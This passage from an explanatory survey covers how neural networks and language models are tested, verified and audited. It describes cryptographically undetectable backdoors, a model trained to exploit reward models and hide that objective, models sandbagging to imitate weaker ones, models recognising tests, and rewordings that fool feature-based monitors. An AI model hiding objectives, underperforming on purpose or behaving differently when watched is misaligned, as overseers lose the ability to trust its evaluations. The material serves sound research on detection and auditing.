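A tester who holds the weights still can't forge a signature, but may notice the part of the network that checks them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction that stays hidden even from someone who reads all the weights. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of cosines, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed while the output weights are trained. The label is the sign of

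w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))

The trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but chooses the supposedly random weights g so that adding a secret vector to x shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. This flips the sign of each cosine, and so flips the label. Under a standard assumption about problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), no efficient algorithm can tell these weights from ordinary random ones. A similar construction works for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

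The theorem also limits verifiers. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network as robust to changes as large as the secret vector. If an efficient, sound verifier could often certify honest networks of this type, its results could be used to tell them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Such a verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all of the honest networks.

### What follows for honest networks

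The 2022 theorems concern a trainer who deliberately plants failures. They do not imply that ordinary training hides failures so well, and gradient searches routinely find failures in ordinary networks. The white-box results cover only networks with random first-layer weights, while practical training usually adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call these results a proof of concept and do not settle whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

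Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the cosine backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples. A tester could therefore show that the network is fragile, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

Their own construction works for deep networks under three conditions. The first layer is a fixed random table that compresses n inputs to m numbers, the later layers neither enlarge nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. The trainer plants a secret vector that can be added to any input, changing the input clearly but the output very little. If m is far smaller than n, nobody can distinguish such a network from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing, even with unlimited computing power.

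This result implies that networks of this type trained in good faith also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find these pairs. A property that forbids such pairs is therefore false for these networks, but no efficient tester or verifier can produce a counterexample.

A backdoor planted only through training data is easier to recover. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who influences training only through the labels of examples. If training can learn the secret rule that triggers the backdoor, a defender with enough labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Otherwise, the network never acquires the backdoor. However, the defender needs as many examples as the attacker used, including inputs that trigger the backdoor, and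 a tester who suspects nothing has no such examples.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client can try to prevent tampering by supplying the random numbers and demanding a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them as agreed. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach also doesn't suit a client who relies on the trainer's expertise to design the training method.

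Training the finished network a little further may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. They suggest a form of randomized smoothing instead, which neutralises a backdoor if the added noise is much larger than the change to the input that triggers it. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change.

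*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids running the model on or near a suspicious input. Suppose the right answer is always 3x + 1, and an attacker has made the model return 100 at x = 5. A user can run the model at x = 1 and x = 2, get 4 and 7, and extend the straight line to x = 5, which gives the correct answer of 16. When an input consists of many numbers, the method picks two points on a line through the suspicious input, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The attacker can't have corrupted most ordinary inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate. The method repeats this several times and takes the median of the answers.

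The method needs only black-box access, and the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But it requires the right answers to follow a nearly linear rule. To guarantee an error of at most δ with n input variables, the basic version also needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 3,072 variables, the model's error must be about 61,000 times smaller than δ. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have versions for polynomials and for some yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. They also show that no such method can work without some assumption about the right answers.

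## Testing language models with billions of parameters

Large language models are hard to verify because they are so big and because nobody has a good definition of a small change to a text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that SMT solvers and abstract interpretation, which includes bound propagation, so far work only on small networks. It predicts that verifiers will eventually be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Recent proofs cover individual parts of language models, or sets of inputs that contain hardly any real texts. A tester can run a whole model on any text, but must then estimate how it behaves on texts that were not tested.

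### Which inputs are close to a text

A language model splits a text into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers, its embedding. GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, uses 768 numbers per token. A verifier can let each number vary by up to some amount ε, as it does with pixel values. But unlike a slightly altered picture, which is still a picture, a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token.

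Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* that values of ε between 0.001 and 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest text with one token replaced. At that size, the only real text in the set is the original, which a tester can check with one run of the model. A proof for the whole set can still show that a behaviour doesn't depend on the exact numbers, but it covers no change that a user could type.

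Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a set that contains real alternatives. For each token, they take the embeddings of its synonyms and form the convex hull, the smallest set that contains these points and every line segment between any two of its points. They then combine the hulls of all tokens. If 20 words have five options each, the resulting set covers 5²⁰ sentences, or about 95 trillion, and a proof for the set would hold for all of them. A counterexample might not be a sentence, because the set also contains all the points between the synonyms, which match no text.

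### What researchers have proved about GPT-2

GPT-2 small has slightly fewer parameters than VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 verification contest, but its attention layers make it much harder to bound. For each token, an attention head gives the tokens in the text weights that add up to 1 and mixes their information in those proportions. Zhang and colleagues prove statements such as "for every input in the set, this head gives its largest weight to the same token".

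A verifier sometimes needs the fact that the weights sum to 1 to complete a proof. Suppose it has shown that the first of three weights lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. From these ranges alone, the first two could both be 0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the first is larger. But the three lowest values already add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first exceeds the second by 0.2.

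Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that respond to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences that each contain a name twice. On the unchanged sentences, one head behaved as expected in all 60 cases and the other in 36. With ε = 0.0005, the proofs succeeded for all 60 sentences with the first head but for only one with the second. With ε = 0.002, both heads failed. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing single inputs could not have revealed this difference, although the heads already performed differently on the unchanged sentences.

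These proofs cover single heads in the first layer. To reach later layers, the method replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the original input and adds a remainder for the error. For example, if x starts at 1 and changes by up to 0.1, the straight-line approximation of x² gives values from 0.8 to 1.2. Its largest error is 0.01, so the true values lie between 0.79 and 1.21. This error is easy to calculate exactly for x². For GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues have a formula that gives a provable limit on the error, but in practice they use a tighter limit, which they estimate from samples and double as a safety margin.

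Zhang and colleagues describe all their results as sound, and the first-layer proofs may well be. The results for several layers depend on a remainder estimated from samples. Like a sampled Lipschitz constant, this estimate can be too low if the samples miss a steep region, even after it is doubled. They searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and ε and found none, which makes large errors unlikely on such inputs but doesn't prove that the estimate is correct.

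The method also slows down as models grow. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, it certified 41.1% of cases, while an attack failed to break 90.9%, so about half of the cases remained undecided. Each sample took about 45 minutes for an input of 8,192 numbers, which is eight tokens at 1,024 numbers per token.

### Checking one layer at a time

Verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so Ladner and Althoff check only the tools that researchers use to interpret it. Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce a layer's values using a small number of active features. Another program then labels each feature with a description of the texts that activate it. These labels are useful only if the second network closely matches the model.

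To check this, Ladner and Althoff feed the same values to the model's layer and to its replacement, subtract one output from the other, and use a verifier to prove that no difference exceeds a limit δ. They find the smallest δ that the verifier can prove with a binary search, and use an attack to search for inputs that make the difference as large as possible. The attack may miss the worst input, so the true maximum lies between the two numbers. From GPT-2's second layer onward, both numbers tend to rise with depth, so loose bounds alone don't explain the growing mismatch. Training the autoencoder to account for the verifier's bounds reduced the proved limit in one middle layer by about 90%.

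The verifier needs a set of possible inputs for each layer. Ladner and Althoff build this set from the values they observed when they ran the model on altered sentences, so the proof holds for those values and everything between them. A sentence they didn't test could produce values outside the set.

They propose to close this gap by connecting the layers. If a verifier proves, for every block of the model, that all its outputs fall inside the set checked for the next block, the proofs together cover the whole model. At present the outputs don't fit inside the checked sets. For the autoencoder in layer 6 of GPT-2, the checked set would have to be about five times as large. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining parts of the model to tighten its outputs, which an outside auditor of a finished product usually can't do.

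### A proof about the last few thousand weights

A verifier can handle much larger language models if it ignores nearly all of their parameters. For example, the verification contest's sentence classifiers leave out the language model that produces their inputs. Ladner and colleagues list 1,080 tasks for these classifiers, almost a third of the regular track, so a tool's total reflects its performance on such small networks more than on language models.

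Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, apply the idea to guardrail classifiers, which decide whether a text is harmful before or after a language model handles it. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise toxic texts. In each, the language model turns the whole text into one list of numbers x, and a final step computes

σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

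The classifier labels a text toxic if the result is above a threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B, w has 4,096 entries, so the verifier analyzes about 4,000 of the model's 8 billion parameters.

Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each language model, rotated the axes to fit the resulting points, and drew the smallest box that contained them. Since σ is an increasing function, the lowest score in a box lies at a corner, and the verifier finds it by taking the end of each range that gives the lower score. This takes a single pass over the weights and is exact.

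Every box contained a point that the classifier would pass as harmless. Such a point may not represent any toxic text, so Kezins and colleagues go too far in calling these points safety holes. For example, suppose a language model turns four toxic texts into the points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with w = (1, 3) and b = 4. The values of w·x + b are 7, 1, 7 and 1, so the classifier gives each text a probability of at least 0.73 of being toxic. The smallest box around these points also contains the corner (−3, −1), where the value is −2 and the probability is 0.12, but none of the texts is at that corner. With thousands of dimensions, nearly all the corners of a box are empty.

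Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't turn their counterexamples back into texts. Without a text, nobody can run the whole classifier to confirm the failure, and that confirmation is normally what makes a counterexample convincing.

The boxes also separate toxic texts from harmless ones poorly. On texts that Kezins and colleagues held out, the Llama box contained only 23% of the toxic ones, so even a successful proof would not have covered the other 77%. The GPT-2 box contained 83% of the toxic texts but also many harmless ones, for which a low score is correct. Drawing several smaller boxes didn't solve the problem.

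They also tried fitting bell curves to the points instead of boxes. A bell curve remains a bell curve after a weighted sum, so they can calculate exactly how much of it lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balances missed toxic texts against false alarms, they report coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. As with RoMA, the method that extrapolates failure rates from a fitted curve, the accuracy of these figures depends on how well the curves fit. The figures describe points drawn from the curves, and new kinds of toxic text may fall elsewhere.

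### Running the whole model

A tester who runs the complete model doesn't have to decide what its internal numbers mean. The input is real text, and the run includes the tokenizer, every layer and any filters the developer has added. The run also takes little computation. A transformer uses most of its weights once per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, roughly half as many as VGG-16 needs for one picture. A text of 1,000 tokens would take about 1.6 seconds on the processor assumed earlier, which sustains 10 trillion operations per second.

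A tester who runs a model on one wording of a request learns little about how it will respond to other wordings. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. Testers therefore need to try many versions of each request.

Language models also have a source of variation that image classifiers don't. The model returns a probability for every possible next token, and a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. Suppose a model gives a forbidden token a probability of 1% at each of 20 steps. Greedy decoding never produces it, but sampling produces it at least once in about 18% of runs (1 − 0.99²⁰).

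*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) studies a specialised GPT-2 model that turns the description of a part into a sequence of operations. Accuracy measured on the most likely sequence doesn't show how probable the alternatives are. The paper's method uses the model's whole distribution to calculate how likely the model is to violate a rule of the domain, and how often sampling combined with a filter would produce a correct plan that greedy decoding misses.

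A tester who wants to know how likely a model is to give one particular answer can learn far more from token probabilities than from sampled answers. If the answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, its probability is one in ten billion. A tester who can read the probabilities can calculate this in a single run by feeding in the answer and multiplying them. With only sampled answers, the tester would need about ten billion runs to see it once. But most harmful behaviours can take too many forms to list, so their total probability can't be calculated this way.

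Agarwal and colleagues suggest a way to reason about a model using only its sampled answers. Their statistical test checks whether the distribution of answers is close to that of a weighted automaton, which existing tools can analyse. If the absolute differences in probability between the two add up to at most ε, the probability of any group of answers differs by at most ε/2. With ε = 0.02, an answer that the automaton never gives could still appear once in a hundred answers from the real model. The approach is therefore better suited to studying a model's common behaviour than its rare failures.

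### Estimating very rare outputs

A popular model may answer billions of requests, so a failure that occurs once in ten million can happen hundreds of times in use but will almost never appear in a test of a few thousand. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often a model would choose a particular unlikely token as its top prediction for the next token, given texts drawn at random from a specified distribution.

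One of Wu and Hilton's approaches is importance sampling, which draws dangerous inputs more often than they normally occur and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a failure occurs exactly when a text contains a certain word, and one text in a million does. A tester can put the word into half of the test texts and count each failure as 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths, of a failure. If 500 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, which is the correct rate of one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to decide which tokens to draw more often.

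The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal values or logits and calculates how much of its probability falls where the model would output the rare token. It can estimate the token's probability without finding an input that produces it, but the estimate depends on the distribution being accurate far from the observed data.

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running each model about four billion times. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. The result is encouraging for white-box testing, but the models are tiny, and the target was a single token rather than recognisably harmful behaviour.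 Importance sampling also underestimates the risk if the search misses an important group of inputs.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues estimate the probability that a full-size model responds to each test request with an unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Most of these probabilities are extremely small, but a few are much larger, and the largest grows predictably with the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶, the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁵ and the worst of 10,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the trend continues, the worst of 100,000 will have about 10⁻³.

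Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This saves a great deal of testing, but it assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did. A new kind of request might not follow the trend, and testers could not tell this from the forecast.

### Audits with different levels of access

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known comparison of access levels, an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even where those programs reward the wrong thing. The model also learned not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what to look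 for.

Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model texts and read its answers, and it didn't find the objective. This result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the weights helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues. Chance or skill may also have affected the result, since only one team had restricted access.

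Internal access was less decisive in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) by Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Tests based on outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Methods that read activations looked more promising, but the first team could train models in ways that misled these methods.

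Changing the weights worked better than reading them. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of the task restored its full ability. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

Internal readings can also mislead an auditor when nobody intends them to. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features of sparse autoencoders before and after small changes to a sentence. They divided the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one, so identical lists score 1. The table gives averages over all layers.

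| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 |

A score of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 features stay the same, and 0.13 means about five. In one example, a small change in wording shifted the features for a request about growing a pathogen from disease to workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would have stopped the original request but let the reworded one through.

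The model itself may process the new sentence differently, so the autoencoder isn't always at fault. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. Even after Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every permitted change. So an auditor with full access to the weights still has to test whether the readings match their labels.

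### When a model can recognise a test

Estimating a model's failure rate from a sample of test inputs assumes that the model behaves the same way on those inputs as on any others. If 3,000 random test questions produce no failures, the failure rate for such questions is probably below 0.1%. But test questions often have a recognisable style, such as a neat multiple-choice format or an artificial scenario. If the model's behaviour depends on that style, the 0.1% limit applies only to inputs that look like tests.

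In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues asked several models to tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and conversations from 61 datasets. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

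The experiment shows that models can distinguish many tests from real use when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result. A tester who sees only outputs has trouble finding out whether they do, because every attempt to compare the two situations is itself a test. More realistic tests help, as does checking records of real use. With access to activations, a tester can also look for an internal signal that separates tests from ordinary requests, suppress it, and run the same test again. If the behaviour changes, the original result was unreliable, but if it stays the same, the tester may have suppressed the wrong signal.

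### How much access auditors need

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outputs alone can't support a thorough audit. Gradients make searches for failures more effective, activations can help explain a failure, and an auditor who can retrain a model may bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Casper and colleagues also ask for information from outside the model, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. The experiment with the hidden objective, published a year later, fits this last request particularly well.

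Developers have reasons to refuse auditors this access, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the training methods and data are valuable trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can benefit from the weights without having a copy. A developer could offer an interface that returns gradients and activations, or let auditors work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. These arrangements reduce the risk of a leak but leave the developer in control of what auditors can do. Someone must also check that the interface runs the same model that customers use.

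Levy and Perl (2026) say that companies overwhelmingly deploy their proprietary models as black boxes. Even if an interface returned gradients and activations, testers would still need a model's weights to encode it as formulas, unless its developer agreed to run the verifier for them.
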